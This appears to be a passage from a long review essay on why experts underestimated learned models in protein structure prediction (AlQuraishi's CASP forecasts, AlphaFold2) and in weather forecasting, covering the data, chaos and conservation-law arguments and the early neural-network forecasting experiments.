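The best dated forecast is from February 2015, when the biologist Jonathan King told his students at MIT that protein structure would be predictable from sequence alone within five to ten years, according to lecture notes in *Protein folding 01* (2015). AlphaFold2 arrived less than six years later, although it also used related sequences and known structures, so it did not work from sequence alone in the strict sense. The notes don't include King's reasons for the estimate. According to the notes, nobody yet knew which areas of knowledge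 would matter most for a solution. This was a fair warning, since the solution came from DeepMind, an AI company known for its board-game programs.

### AlQuraishi's forecast of December 2018

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist now at Columbia University, made the fullest forecast in his blog essay *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He had just attended the CASP13 meeting, where DeepMind's first entry came top for proteins without a usable template. He had also entered his own neural network, which did badly.

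AlQuraishi calculated how much the best average GDT score on these difficult proteins had risen per round since 2012. In 2018 the second-placed group improved by almost exactly that amount, and AlphaFold improved by about twice as much. He called this "two CASPs in one". If the faster pace continued, the average would reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years, and he thought the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape could then be considered solved. Elsewhere in the essay he estimated that this would take about five years.

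He saw no real reason for this trend to continue without new ideas, because experimenters were not producing new structures any faster than before, so waiting for more data would not help. He also thought some people had left the meeting too optimistic, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". He expected its excellent engineering to give a one-time boost.

AlQuraishi's view of the field's progress depended on the version of the problem. He thought existing methods could already predict the overall fold very well in perhaps 30% of cases and reasonably well in another 20%. Drug design needs an accuracy of about 1 Å where the drug binds, and he was not sure there had been any detectable progress towards that. He thought predicting a structure from a single sequence without related sequences, which would be useful for mutated or artificial proteins, could be 20 years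 away. He considered the field "very far" from understanding how a protein moves as it folds.

The peer-reviewed version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), called the problem "far from solved" but kept the estimate of about five years for the overall shape. AlQuraishi was a little more hopeful about data, because the number of known sequences was growing exponentially and this would almost guarantee better predictions even if nobody improved the methods. AlQuraishi now said that "new conceptual breakthroughs" were needed only for predicting arbitrary proteins from individual sequences. Two years later, Schultz and colleagues used almost the same words about weather forecasting, and they too were writing about a bigger goal than the one that learned models soon reached.

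### What the doubts were about

The most common doubt was about how soon accurate prediction would come, though nobody in these reviews denied that it was possible. Dill and MacCallum described a field that still could not accurately predict nine out of ten structures, and AlQuraishi thought predicting the details of a structure would take much longer than predicting its outline.

The doubt about physics was weaker than it looks in hindsight. AlQuraishi noted in 2019 that physics-based methods, such as Rosetta, were still the main approach for proteins without many known relatives. But he expected learned models to offer another way forward as researchers built more physics and chemistry into them, which is quite close to what DeepMind did.

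Proteins with few relatives were a more serious worry. The methods of the time often needed 100,000 to a million related sequences to find a coevolution signal, and AlphaFold had done poorly on some proteins at CASP13 because they had too few. AlphaFold2 largely resolved this worry within two years. AlQuraishi found that its accuracy hardly seemed to depend on how many relatives a protein had. It still needed a set of related sequences as input, though, so he did not consider prediction from a single sequence solved.

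Finally, some academics suspected that DeepMind had only sped up normal progress. According to AlQuraishi, he and many of his colleagues first feared that the company had outsmarted them with a brilliant insight. They were relieved to find the ideas familiar, and then slightly belittled the achievement as incremental and credited it to the wealth of Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. He thought they were about half right. By his estimate, half of AlphaFold's advantage came from simple good ideas and half from sophisticated engineering, and academic groups should be able to make large gains fairly soon. This was a reasonable description of 2018. Moult, who had seen every round of CASP, later told Durrani, in Chemistry World's report on the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry, that the result had been a surprise "but not one that blew your socks off". But academics were wrong to expect DeepMind's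 second entry to be another step of the same kind.

In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XIII*, CASP's organisers reported "dramatic progress" on proteins without templates and credited it to deep learning. There were few clues elsewhere to what was coming. *Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence*, a review published in mid-November 2020, about two weeks before CASP announced AlphaFold2's results, presented two programs, AlphaFold and South Korea's GALAXY, as accurate and "emerging rapidly". The review ranked programs partly by how often researchers cited them, which is a poor way to identify promising new ones.

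DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had been far more confident. In 2016, after the company's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, a documentary crew filmed Hassabis telling a colleague, "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding" (Fortune, 2020). Around the same time, some of his staff spent a week training a program to play Foldit, an online game in which people fold proteins. They had found the problem by searching for "grand challenges in biology".

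Hassabis was right, but in 2016 it would have been hard to know how seriously to take him. Many people in the early years of CASP were sure they had the right algorithm. Silvio Tosatto, a bioinformatician at the University of Padua, told Saplakoglu that some had expected to become millionaires and others to win a Nobel prize immediately. DeepMind differed from them in having a record of success on other hard problems, and after December 2018 it also had a first place at CASP.

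### November 2020

The CASP14 assessors saw the predictions months before anyone else, without knowing whose they were. At an online meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said the leading group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". This may be the best evidence of how unexpected the result was, because Grishin was reacting to the numbers before DeepMind could publicise them. Moult told Durrani that the organisers went through the results one by one, and that they were delighted by the first good prediction of a difficult protein but became bewildered as more followed.

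AlQuraishi published a second essay, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), in the week after the meeting. When he first heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed that it had reached a median GDT of about 80, and he was impressed that it had done in two years what he had expected to take four. A few days later he learned that the real figure was 92.4, and he wrote that he had never expected to see science move so fast. He had wondered whether the proteins were unusually easy that year, or whether many predictions were poor despite the high median, but neither was true.

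Some people on Twitter quoted his 2018 essay as a correct prediction, but he insisted that it was not. He explained that he had privately expected most predictions to pass 90 only in the late 2020s, and that he might even have said this was impossible without simulating the physics. He had not written down either view in 2018, so they are memories rather than forecasts. They are more believable than most such memories because he was turning down credit.

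Later accounts of the meeting are more dramatic than AlQuraishi's essay of December 2020. In 2024 he told Saplakoglu, "I was in shock", and added that "a lot of people were in denial". But he wrote in the essay that the specialists were more united than anyone else in accepting the result, even though it made parts of their own research obsolete. Blopig (2020), a protein informatics blog, also called AlphaFold2 "astoundingly" good in December 2020. Some people may well have been in denial for a few hours or days, but the essay is the better guide to how the field as a whole reacted, because he wrote it at the time. Saplakoglu also goes too far in writing that the researchers had little reason to expect 2020 to be any different from earlier rounds. The previous round had been the best in CASP's history, and AlQuraishi had published a steeply rising trend line.

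Scientists in neighbouring fields were more reserved. In *DeepMind and CASP14*, dated 4 December 2020, the crystallographer Helliwell accepted that there had been an "undoubted breakthrough" but wanted to know how precisely AlphaFold2 placed each atom. He also believed that it could not yet estimate its own accuracy on a protein of unknown structure. But AlQuraishi reported the same month that AlphaFold2 did estimate the error in each part of a protein, and that DeepMind could apparently tell from these estimates that its prediction for one of the coronavirus proteins was poor.

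Many structure prediction researchers had mixed feelings. One speaker at the closing session compared it to a child leaving home. Baker remembered "gloom and doom" among established professors, who feared that technology companies would take over structural biology. But he was excited and wanted to learn how DeepMind had done it. Minkyung Baek, a researcher in his laboratory, started to work this out before DeepMind released its code, and soon had a program nearly as accurate as AlphaFold2.

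Baek's success suggests that by 2020 the problem was within reach of an academic group too. She knew that a solution existed and roughly what it looked like, which was a great advantage, but she did not need DeepMind's code or its large team.

### What the specialists said they had missed

Before 2010, confusion between direct and indirect links spoiled contact maps. Moult learned only later that statisticians had known about this problem for decades. He told Saplakoglu that, looking back, you would think, "How could I be so stupid?" Talking to the right statistician might have saved the field several years.

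AlQuraishi had already blamed the way academics worked in his 2018 essay. Because CASP ran every two years, groups kept their best ideas secret until the results came out. Before CASP13, Jinbo Xu's group had learned to predict distances between amino acids, which give more information than a list of contacts, but used a basic method to turn them into a structure. Yang Zhang's group had a sophisticated method for building structures but gave it only contacts. AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough that they might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. He also complained that university laboratories employed very few professional software engineers, and that drug companies had neglected a problem that obviously mattered to them.

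Habit also played a part. Almost everyone predicted contacts first, then fed them into a complicated folding program. DeepMind's team did this too at first, and discovered only halfway through CASP13 that a much simpler calculation worked just as well. AlQuraishi had met resistance when he proposed a network that went directly from sequence to structure, and his own version was not competitive. Two years later, AlphaFold2 showed that the general idea was sound.

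By 2020 he put more weight on organisation. AlphaFold2's summary for CASP listed 18 joint first authors, which would be very unusual at a university, where young researchers need to make their own names. DeepMind's staff were experienced, had few administrative duties and all worked towards the same result. He also wrote that they were not interchangeable, and that a different team at DeepMind would probably have got a different outcome. If so, nobody could have forecast the date from the state of the field alone.

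Specialists still disagree about how hard protein structure prediction was. Lupas and colleagues suspected that the problem had been too hard for the human mind, and that AlphaFold2 succeeded partly because training the whole network at once eliminated human bias. AlQuraishi concluded that the problem was, in some ways, easier than expected.

John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold2 team, gave Durrani a third account. He said the first AlphaFold used essentially the same kind of network as image recognition software, and the team then designed new kinds of network around what it knew about proteins, evolution, geometry and physics. AlQuraishi later found that AlphaFold2 could beat the original AlphaFold with only 1% of the training data. Jumper took this to mean that building in the knowledge was worth having about a hundred times more data.

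Jumper has an obvious interest in crediting his team's ideas over Alphabet's computers, but his explanation is supported by an experiment, whereas Lupas and colleagues were writing before DeepMind had published its method in full. The two accounts also partly agree, since the network learned how to get from sequences to a structure, but people who understood proteins designed it. AlQuraishi was right in 2018 that new structures were not arriving any faster, but his worry about data was misplaced because a better design could get far more out of the structures biologists already had.

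AlQuraishi said his forecast was bad because he had predicted a scientific discovery as if it were an engineering project. Competent engineers know roughly which pieces a project needs, so they can estimate how long it will take. Nobody knows the route to a discovery in advance, so it might take a year or a century. He now thought most of the remaining cases, including groups of proteins that bind together, were engineering problems, though he warned that some might take more work than the original problem had. He made an exception for the process of folding itself, which he said might take five years or a hundred to solve.

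The organisers of CASP have also raised their expectations. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), they recalled that the early rounds tested whether prediction methods were useful at all. The assessors now mostly ask how close the field is to not needing experiments.

### Why protein scientists wrote fewer predictions of failure

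By 2018, hardly any protein scientists had a motive to argue that learning from data could not work. Their best predictions already depended on statistics, and the leading groups were all using neural networks in some form. They also had no physics-based method to defend like the one in weather forecasting, which worked very well and got better every year. Anyone who proposed to replace that method had to explain why, and sceptics like Palmer had good reasons to argue back.

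CASP also gave protein scientists 24 years of blind test results that they could plot and extrapolate, as AlQuraishi did. Researchers working on learned weather models had no common benchmark until 2020, and their sceptics relied more on general arguments about data and chaos. This helps to explain why the two fields made different mistakes. Palmer was wrong about whether learned models would ever compete at seven to ten days, while AlQuraishi correctly predicted the direction of progress but misjudged its speed.

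He was roughly right about how fast most of the field would improve. He later said that in 2018 he had expected the typical error to fall to about 4 Å by 2022, and the second-best group at CASP14 was roughly on that course. On moderately difficult proteins, the best of the other teams typically scored about 75, against about 90 for AlphaFold2, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. The surprise came almost entirely from one team. In weather forecasting, several groups made similar advances within about a year, including Ryan Keisler working alone, so the sceptics there had underestimated the whole approach.

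There is less evidence on proteins than on weather, however, and much of it comes from one man, AlQuraishi. He wrote in 2020 that his first essay had made him the spokesperson for a field too large and varied for him to represent, and he listed other people readers should consult. The scientists who went to CASP had also chosen to spend years on structure prediction, and people who think a problem is hopeless tend to work on something else. Biologists who expected no solution in their lifetimes had little reason to write a paper saying so, whereas ECMWF had to decide whether to spend money on learned models, and its scientists had to give their reasons.

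## The theoretical arguments for doubt, and where they failed

Most of the sceptics' theoretical arguments contained something true. No past day matches today's weather across a whole hemisphere, chaos limits every forecast, and no computer could try every shape a protein might take. The sceptics went wrong when they used these facts about the atmosphere and proteins to judge what a neural network could learn.

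### Too little data

The argument about data goes back to Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who discovered that weather is chaotic. In the 1960s he searched five years of twice-daily weather maps for analogues, which are pairs of days when the weather across the northern hemisphere was nearly the same. A forecaster who found a good analogue for today could predict tomorrow's weather from what happened the day after the analogue. Lorenz found many mediocre analogues but no really good ones.

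Huug van den Dool's estimate of 10³⁰ years is so large because the time needed to find a close match for a given day's weather grows exponentially with the number of independent ways in which the weather can vary. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 independent numbers described the hemisphere's weather, and that two random days had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing closely on each. The chance that they agreed on all 30 would be 1 in 10³⁰. If three numbers were enough, a thousand days would probably contain a match.

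Chantry and colleagues counted about 10,000 days of good satellite observations. Compared with the 10³⁰ years needed to find matches, even a record a million times longer would make no real difference. This limit on finding matches still holds.

But a neural network can make a prediction without finding a past match. To predict how far a ball will fly, someone could search for an earlier throw at the same speed and angle, as analogue forecasting does, or fit a curve through a few dozen throws and read off the answer for a throw that nobody has made, as a neural network does. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this difference as one of the main reasons why the old estimates were so far out.

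Finding a close match among past days takes far more data than fitting a simple rule. If the weather varies in *d* independent ways, the distance from today to the most similar of *n* past days shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many days, or about a billion times as many when *d* is 30. A rule that predicts each quantity as a weighted sum of the 30 numbers describing today's weather has only 30 unknowns per quantity, so a few hundred days would be enough to estimate them well. The real atmosphere is more complicated than that, but over a few hours it changes smoothly, and similar starting states lead to similar results.

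In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained five well-known learned models in many sizes and found that wide, shallow networks did better than narrow, deep ones with the same number of parameters. GraphCast's design performed well even with a single round of exchange between neighbouring points. The researchers concluded that a simple, nearly linear rule describes how weather changes over six hours quite well. This may be too strong, because another group found that deeper networks did better when it trained with more computing power.

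Yu and colleagues also measured how fast the error falls as a network processes more training examples. For Microsoft's Aurora model, ten times as many examples cut the squared error by a factor of about 3.2. For a method that searches for matches in 30 dimensions, ten times as many examples would cut it by only about 14%. The comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues counted the examples a network had processed, not the length of the archive, but the gap is so wide that the two methods clearly don't have the same problem.

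### Counting local examples

The sceptics also misleadingly counted each global state as a single example of "the weather". By that count, forty years at four states a day gives about 58,000 examples (40 × 365 × 4), which is very few for a network with hundreds of millions of parameters.

However, the weather in Paris six hours from now depends almost entirely on the present weather within about 1,100 km. A strong jet stream, blowing at about 50 metres per second, carries air that far in six hours. Sound and a few other waves travel much faster but have little effect on the weather. A circle with a radius of 1,100 km covers about 3.7 million square kilometres, or roughly 1/140 of the Earth's surface. The 58,000 global states therefore contain about 8 million regional examples of how weather changes over six hours.

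These examples overlap a great deal, because the weather at noon resembles the weather at six in the morning and neighbouring regions share the same large systems. Examples from a tropical ocean are also of little help in predicting the weather in Greenland. But even if only one example in a hundred added something new, 80,000 would remain, each containing thousands of grid points. A network that applies the same parameters everywhere can learn about Atlantic storms from Pacific ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which learned models successfully applied what they had learned in one region to another.

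A ten-day forecast depends on conditions across much of the globe, but the network doesn't need the 10³⁰ years of data to learn to make one, because it makes forty six-hour forecasts in a row and needs only the regional rule for each. Rasp and Thuerey's best networks of 2020 instead jumped three or five days ahead in one step. Rasp and Thuerey found that as the forecast got longer, the area affecting their forecast for London stretched further west and the networks memorised their training data more. This one-step design probably made the shortage of data look worse than it was.

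Van den Dool described two partial ways around this problem in 1994. He noted that good analogues exist for small areas, or when the weather is described by only two or three numbers. He also proposed combining several past days into an artificial analogue. This worked better than any single past day for at least one task, estimating surface weather in the United States from the pressure pattern higher up. People who later quoted his number to show that learning from data was hopeless left out both points.

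### What the data argument leaves standing

Having only 40 years of data does limit how much a model can learn. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, looked for this limit by training a plain, general-purpose network in many sizes on the hourly ERA5 record, which has about 350,000 states. A version with 204 million parameters beat the IFS and matched GraphCast after about six hours of training on 32 graphics processors.

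They then used the results from their smaller networks to predict how well two much larger ones would do. One had 385 million parameters and went through the training data about 6 times, and the other had 1.24 billion and went through it about 14 times. Both did worse than predicted, most likely because they had begun to memorise the data. Stronger safeguards against memorising helped the larger network somewhat, but did not bring it up to the predicted score.

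Rasp and Thuerey were therefore right that a fixed amount of data limits forecast skill. But they thought the limit was below the skill of the operational IFS, and it turned out to be higher. They could not have worked out the limit from any theory available in 2020. Hassanzadeh and colleagues still describe developing a theory that links the amount of data to forecast accuracy as an open problem.

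The argument is also sound for rare events, because counting regional examples helps only if something similar has happened somewhere on Earth since 1979. The 58,000 states come from a reanalysis, so their number doesn't show that 40 years of scattered observations alone, which are harder to learn from, would be enough.

Van den Dool's calculation about finding two matching states of the atmosphere was valid. But Palmer and others drew an invalid inference from it, because they assumed, without saying so, that learning from past weather requires finding a past state that matches the current one.

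### Conservation laws and stability

Air and energy don't appear from nothing or vanish during a forecast, and designers of physics-based models have put a lot of work into numerical methods that conserve both on a grid. A neural network doesn't have to conserve either, and because each of its steps starts from the output of the last, an error in one step can carry into the next.

A small error that is always in the same direction can therefore build up. If a network lost 0.001% of the atmosphere's mass at every six-hour step, it would lose 0.04% in ten days. That would lower the average surface pressure by about 0.4 hPa, which no forecaster would notice. After a year the loss would be about 1.4%, or 14 hPa, which is serious, and after 46 years it would be about half the atmosphere.

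Instability is more dangerous than steady drift because the errors compound. An error that grows by 5% at each six-hour step is about seven times as large after ten days, and after a year the output is meaningless. Rasp and Thuerey saw errors compound in practice when they tried running their network in short steps.

The sceptics were right that nothing guaranteed a stable forecast, but they were wrong to expect failure for that reason. They reasoned as if a network could satisfy a physical law only when someone had built it in. The atmospheric states in ERA5 nearly satisfy the conservation laws, so a network that reproduces those states well will also nearly satisfy them, which is enough for a ten-day forecast.

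Developers also found ways to keep repeated steps stable. Forecasts usually go wrong because the network amplifies fine-scale noise at every step. A stable network removes this noise, which pulls a slightly unrealistic state back towards a realistic one. To encourage this in training, developers let the network run for several six-hour steps, rather than one, before correcting it for the error at the end, so that it learns to handle its own mistakes. When Subramanian and colleagues did this with four steps during the last part of training, the errors over the following 36 hours fell.

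A network trained to keep its error low several steps ahead produces blurrier forecasts, because it learns to leave out details it can't place reliably. Part of the stability therefore comes from smoothing.

Some learned models now run for far longer than any weather forecast. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models that simulate the atmosphere continuously from late 1978 through 2024. The models trained only on data up to 2014, so the last ten years were a test. Over the full run, a model with six-hour steps feeds its output back to itself about 67,000 times. In experiments of this type, researchers supply the observed sea temperatures, which helps keep the simulated atmosphere from drifting too far. Even so, the belief that learned models must soon become unstable no longer holds.

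Standard scores don't measure whether the models conserve mass and energy. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) propose additional tests in *PhysMetrics.Weather*. To test whether a model conserves dry air, they calculate the total mass of the air from the surface pressure, subtract the water vapour, and fit a straight line to the result over each ten-day forecast. The slope should be close to zero if the model conserves dry air. Other tests check whether the winds fit the pressure pattern, since a forecast of a deep low without strong winds around it is physically unrealistic even if its RMSE is low.

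Kasteleyn and colleagues can't simply require the water and energy budgets to balance, because they don't balance in ERA5 either. Data assimilation adds or removes some heat and moisture whenever it corrects the model towards the observations, so a network could copy ERA5 perfectly and still break the conservation laws a little. It is therefore reasonable to worry about conservation in climate simulations spanning decades, but this was not a valid reason to expect learned models to forecast less accurately than the IFS at five days.

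### Chaos

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, gave the strongest form of the argument from chaos. In a simple chaotic system, a small error doubles at regular intervals. Each halving of the starting error therefore extends the forecast by the same amount of time, and better measurements could in principle extend it indefinitely. The atmosphere, however, contains motions of every size. Errors in the smallest motions grow fastest and then spread to the larger ones, so each halving of the starting error adds less time than the one before.

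Suppose that halving the measurement error extends a useful forecast by one day, and that each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total gain will then never reach two days, however many times forecasters halve the error. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it implies that better measurement cannot extend detailed weather forecasts beyond a fixed limit.

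The limit on predictability comes from the atmosphere and from gaps in the observations, so it is the same for a neural network, a physics-based model and an experienced forecaster. It does not imply that a method without equations will fail. It would favour physics-based models only if they had already reached it, because then no other method could do better.

The argument from chaos implied a limit to weather forecasting, but it never showed that forecasters had reached it. In 1982, Lorenz used 100 days of ECMWF forecasts to estimate how much forecasts could still improve. Their actual errors showed how skilful they already were. To estimate how skilful they could become, he compared forecasts for the same day that ECMWF had made at different times. These start out slightly different, so the rate at which they separate shows how fast a small error would grow even if the model were perfect.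 Lorenz concluded in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. Forecasters achieved part of that improvement in the following decades.

Palmer had also argued that a network with limited data would miss the small features that later grow into large weather systems. He thought such a network could use only the patterns that account for the most variation in the weather, and these small features account for very little.

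That is a good objection to a method that keeps only the top of the list, but a neural network doesn't have to work this way. Training rewards it for reducing forecast error, so it can give a faint pattern a lot of weight if that pattern regularly affects the weather six hours later. ERA5's 31 km grid also easily resolves patterns a few hundred kilometres across, so the network has seen many of them.

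### The missing butterfly

Small errors grow very differently in learned weather models than in the real atmosphere. The standard test is to run several forecasts from almost identical starting states and measure how quickly their winds diverge. In a physics-based model, the tiniest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but in most learned models they grow at a slow, steady rate however small they start. Selz and Craig (2026) found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but only because of numerical noise in the computer.

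Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this flaw and the models' surprising accuracy have the same cause. ERA5 leaves out the smallest and fastest motions, so the networks learn only the average effect of these motions on larger weather systems, and not the rapid error growth that small, fast motions bring.

To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used equations that Lorenz had invented as a miniature atmosphere. The equations have 8 slow variables, which represent large weather systems, and 256 fast ones for small-scale motions. They trained some networks on only the slow variables at long intervals, similar to the data in ERA5, and others of identical design on all the variables at every time step. The networks trained on complete data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks trained on partial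 data.

The researchers then tested Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each version continuously and counted the days until the forecast pattern no longer resembled the real one closely enough to be useful. The 24-hour version lasted 9.3 days and the 1-hour version only 2.0. Tiny differences also grew much faster in the 1-hour version.

Pangu-Weather is weaker evidence than the miniature atmosphere. Its 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version to cover the same period, and every step adds some error. The 1-hour version also eventually produces far too much fine-scale variation, which suggests that something is going wrong besides realistic error growth. In the miniature atmosphere, networks that saw only the slow variables still behaved much like the ERA5 models when they took the shortest possible steps,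 so the number of steps alone can't explain the difference there.

If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, the coarse data that sceptics regarded as a handicap may have helped networks forecast large weather systems. Physics-based models gain from finer grids partly because they can then rely less on parameterisations. A network doesn't need parameterisations, because it learns the average effect of small-scale motions directly from the data.

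The argument from chaos was valid, but it was about the limits of forecasting in general, and those limits still apply to learned models. The real atmosphere amplifies small errors even if a learned model doesn't, and the model's forecasts still go wrong after a week or two. A model without the butterfly effect might also make forecasts look more certain than they are, because its ensembles may spread out too slowly.

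### Levinthal's count

In the late 1960s the American molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated how many shapes a protein could take. If each amino acid in a small protein of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A computer that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need more than 10²⁷ years to get through them, yet real proteins fold in seconds or less.

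Levinthal concluded that something must guide a protein to its shape, because it can't find that shape by trying out the possibilities at random. He didn't conclude that nobody could predict the shape. Protein scientists have generally understood this, and none of the pre-2020 forecasts described earlier relied on his count of possible shapes. Popular accounts, though, often use that count to show how hard prediction is, as if the number of possible answers determined how hard it is to find the right one.

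A huge number of possible arrangements does not by itself make the right one hard to find. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, far more than the number of shapes Levinthal's protein can take, yet anyone can sort the pack in a few minutes. Each card's suit and rank determine its place, so there is no need to try the other orders. The difficulty of a search depends on how much each piece of information narrows the choice.

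The coevolution signal quickly narrows down a protein's possible shapes. Suppose each known contact between two amino acids rules out nine tenths of the remaining shapes. After one contact, 5 × 10⁴⁶ shapes are left, and after 48 there is about one. That is about one contact for every two amino acids in the chain. Real contacts give overlapping information and some predicted ones are wrong, so a real method needs more than 48. But the number of contacts needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain, while the number of shapes grows exponentially.

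Known structures help even more. With a good template, the search begins close to the answer. A network trained on many thousands of structures has also learned which arrangements of the chain are common and which never occur, and this helps even when the protein has no close relative. Most of the 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes are tangles that no natural protein would form, so the network never has to search through them.

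Levinthal's reasoning was valid. It rules out blind search, whether by a protein, a physics-based program or a neural network, but it does not apply to methods that have some guidance. It is still relevant to proteins with few known relatives, because their coevolution signal is weak and the guidance has to come from elsewhere.

### Whether prediction needs simulation

Several of these doubts rested on the belief that a model has to reproduce a physical process to predict its outcome. This belief is reasonable, because a pattern in past data may hold only under past conditions, whereas the laws of motion hold everywhere. A model that follows those laws step by step should give the right answer, including in situations that have never come up.

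The belief that predicting a protein's structure required working out how it folds was wrong. A marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom whatever path it takes, so nobody needs to know the path to predict where it ends up. Similarly, most proteins settle into the same shape every time. AlphaFold2 predicts that shape without working out how the chain gets there, and biologists still can't predict the folding process nearly as well as its result. The belief was easy to hold because the two problems had gone together for so long.

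The weather never settles into a final state that a model could predict. A forecast for day ten has to go through days one to nine, or at least account for what happens in them. Chantry and colleagues wrote in 2021 that skilful forecasts would "implicitly require the representation of the equations of motion". They accepted that a network might in principle learn these equations from data. Learned weather models do move forward through time, so they are simulations in a loose sense, but it is less clear what they simulate.

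The networks have learned at least some real physics. Rasp and Thuerey checked which parts of the map most affected their network's temperature forecasts. For London, it was mainly the area to the west, where most of its weather comes from. For Barbados, where the winds are gentler, it was a rough circle around the island. In single forecasts, however, the network sometimes linked London's temperature three days ahead to conditions near Hawaii. A disturbance needs five or six days just to cross the Atlantic, so the network had evidently learned some coincidences too.

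Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on ERA5 in reverse, to work out yesterday's weather from today's. Calculating this from the laws of physics is practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase differences over time, as when milk spreads through coffee. A calculation that runs backwards has to recreate those differences from almost nothing, so tiny errors grow rapidly. Yet the reversed network gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the normal one.

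A model that had learned the full physics of the atmosphere shouldn't be able to predict the weather backward in time. The networks could, but they had still learned that time has a direction, though less strongly than they would have from complete data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject the possible reading that the networks treat both directions alike, and the evidence supports them. The past was consistently harder to predict than the future, and the gap was generally larger in the tropics, where heat and moisture drive more of the irreversible changes.

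*The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) raises another possibility, that these models do solve physical equations, but not the ones conventional models use. Conventional models don't solve the full equations either. They use parameterisations, and many leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. Forecasting has never had a single correct set of equations, and different sets work well enough for different purposes.

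For weather, the belief was partly right. A model does need to represent how weather systems move and develop, but it can learn this from examples and forecast in six-hour steps without knowing the equations that meteorologists use. The belief is better supported when conditions change in ways the training data don't cover. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work on simplified learned models that lacked some of the relevant variables. Those models failed to reproduce how the system responds to an outside influence. Scientists ask the same kind of question when they study how more carbon dioxide will affect the climate.

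## Early experiments and trend lines: what could have been read from them

Theory could not settle how good learned forecasts would become, but the doubters also had experiments. By late 2020, weather scientists had published a handful, nearly all small and cheap, and protein scientists had blind test scores going back to 1994. Learned models were improving quickly in both fields. A simple extrapolation would have had them coming close to the IFS in weather, and to experimental accuracy for proteins, some time in the 2020s, though the choice of curve could move the date by several years.

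### Local and global networks

Dueben and Bauer trained their 2018 networks on 67,200 hourly maps of Z500, from January 2010 to August 2017. The grid spacing was 6°, or about 670 km at the equator, which left 1,860 points for the whole Earth. They compared two designs. A global network took in all 1,860 values and predicted the change at every point over the next hour. A local network took in a small square of points, at most 9 by 9, and predicted the change only at the middle point. They applied this same network to every point on the map in turn.

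The local network did much better than the global one, which hardly improved on assuming that the weather would not change. Over ten test forecasts, the local network beat that assumption for the full five days. At first it also beat a version of the IFS with a very coarse grid, partly because converting between grids gave the IFS an error from the start. Dueben and Bauer saw the same pattern in a miniature atmosphere with eight large-scale variables, where they could generate two million training examples.

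Both networks learned from the same maps, so the difference came from their design. By a rough count, the global network had about 17 million parameters and the best local one about 29,000, nearly 600 times fewer. The local network did better because it had only one rule to learn, and every map contained many examples of that rule. A careful reader in 2018 could have concluded that the first poor scores were weak evidence of how much a better network could learn from the data.

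The next step, using a convolutional network, was also fairly obvious, since image recognition programs had used them for years. These networks slide small filters across a picture, and stacking several layers of filters lets information from further away reach each point. Dueben and Bauer did not test one because handling the edges of the map correctly would have taken a lot of work. They also thought it might leave less training data for each location, although convolutional networks normally avoid this problem by using the same weights at every location.

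Their other results were less encouraging. Chequerboard patterns grew near the poles until the researchers held the values there fixed, and adding surface temperature did not improve the forecasts of Z500.

### From one hemisphere to a common benchmark

The next year, the Washington group tried convolutional networks in *Can Machines Learn to Predict Weather?* (Weyn, Durran and Caruana, 2019), using 24 years of an American reanalysis of the northern hemisphere on a 2.5° grid. Their fairest comparison was with the barotropic model, because it also starts from Z500 alone. Physics-based models of this kind produced the first computer forecasts in 1950. The networks easily beat the barotropic model at up to three days ahead. They could also forecast weather systems strengthening and weakening, which the barotropic equation cannot do.

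Some extra variables helped. The best network also used the thickness of the layer between 700 and 300 hPa, which depends on the layer's temperature, and had a component that retained information from earlier states. Its error was about 5% lower than that of the other versions. Adding the heights of two more pressure surfaces made no difference. A network whose last layer connected every point to every other scored slightly better than the convolutional design, but it needed far too much memory to be practical on a finer grid, so using local connections was partly a way to save computing power. Training took six to eight hours on a consumer graphics card.

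The group followed with a global model in March 2020, in *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks* (Weyn, Durran and Caruana). They projected the Earth onto the six faces of a cube to avoid badly stretched grid cells near the poles. They also switched to a U-Net, a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry fine detail past its coarser layers, and trained it on 24-hour stretches instead of single steps.

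The 2019 model beat the average for the time of year up to about five days ahead, the new one up to about seven, and ECMWF's model up to about nine. Weyn and colleagues concluded that they had roughly halved the gap to ECMWF's model in a year, from four days to two. The comparison between their two models is loose, because the earlier one covered only one hemisphere and was trained on a different reanalysis.

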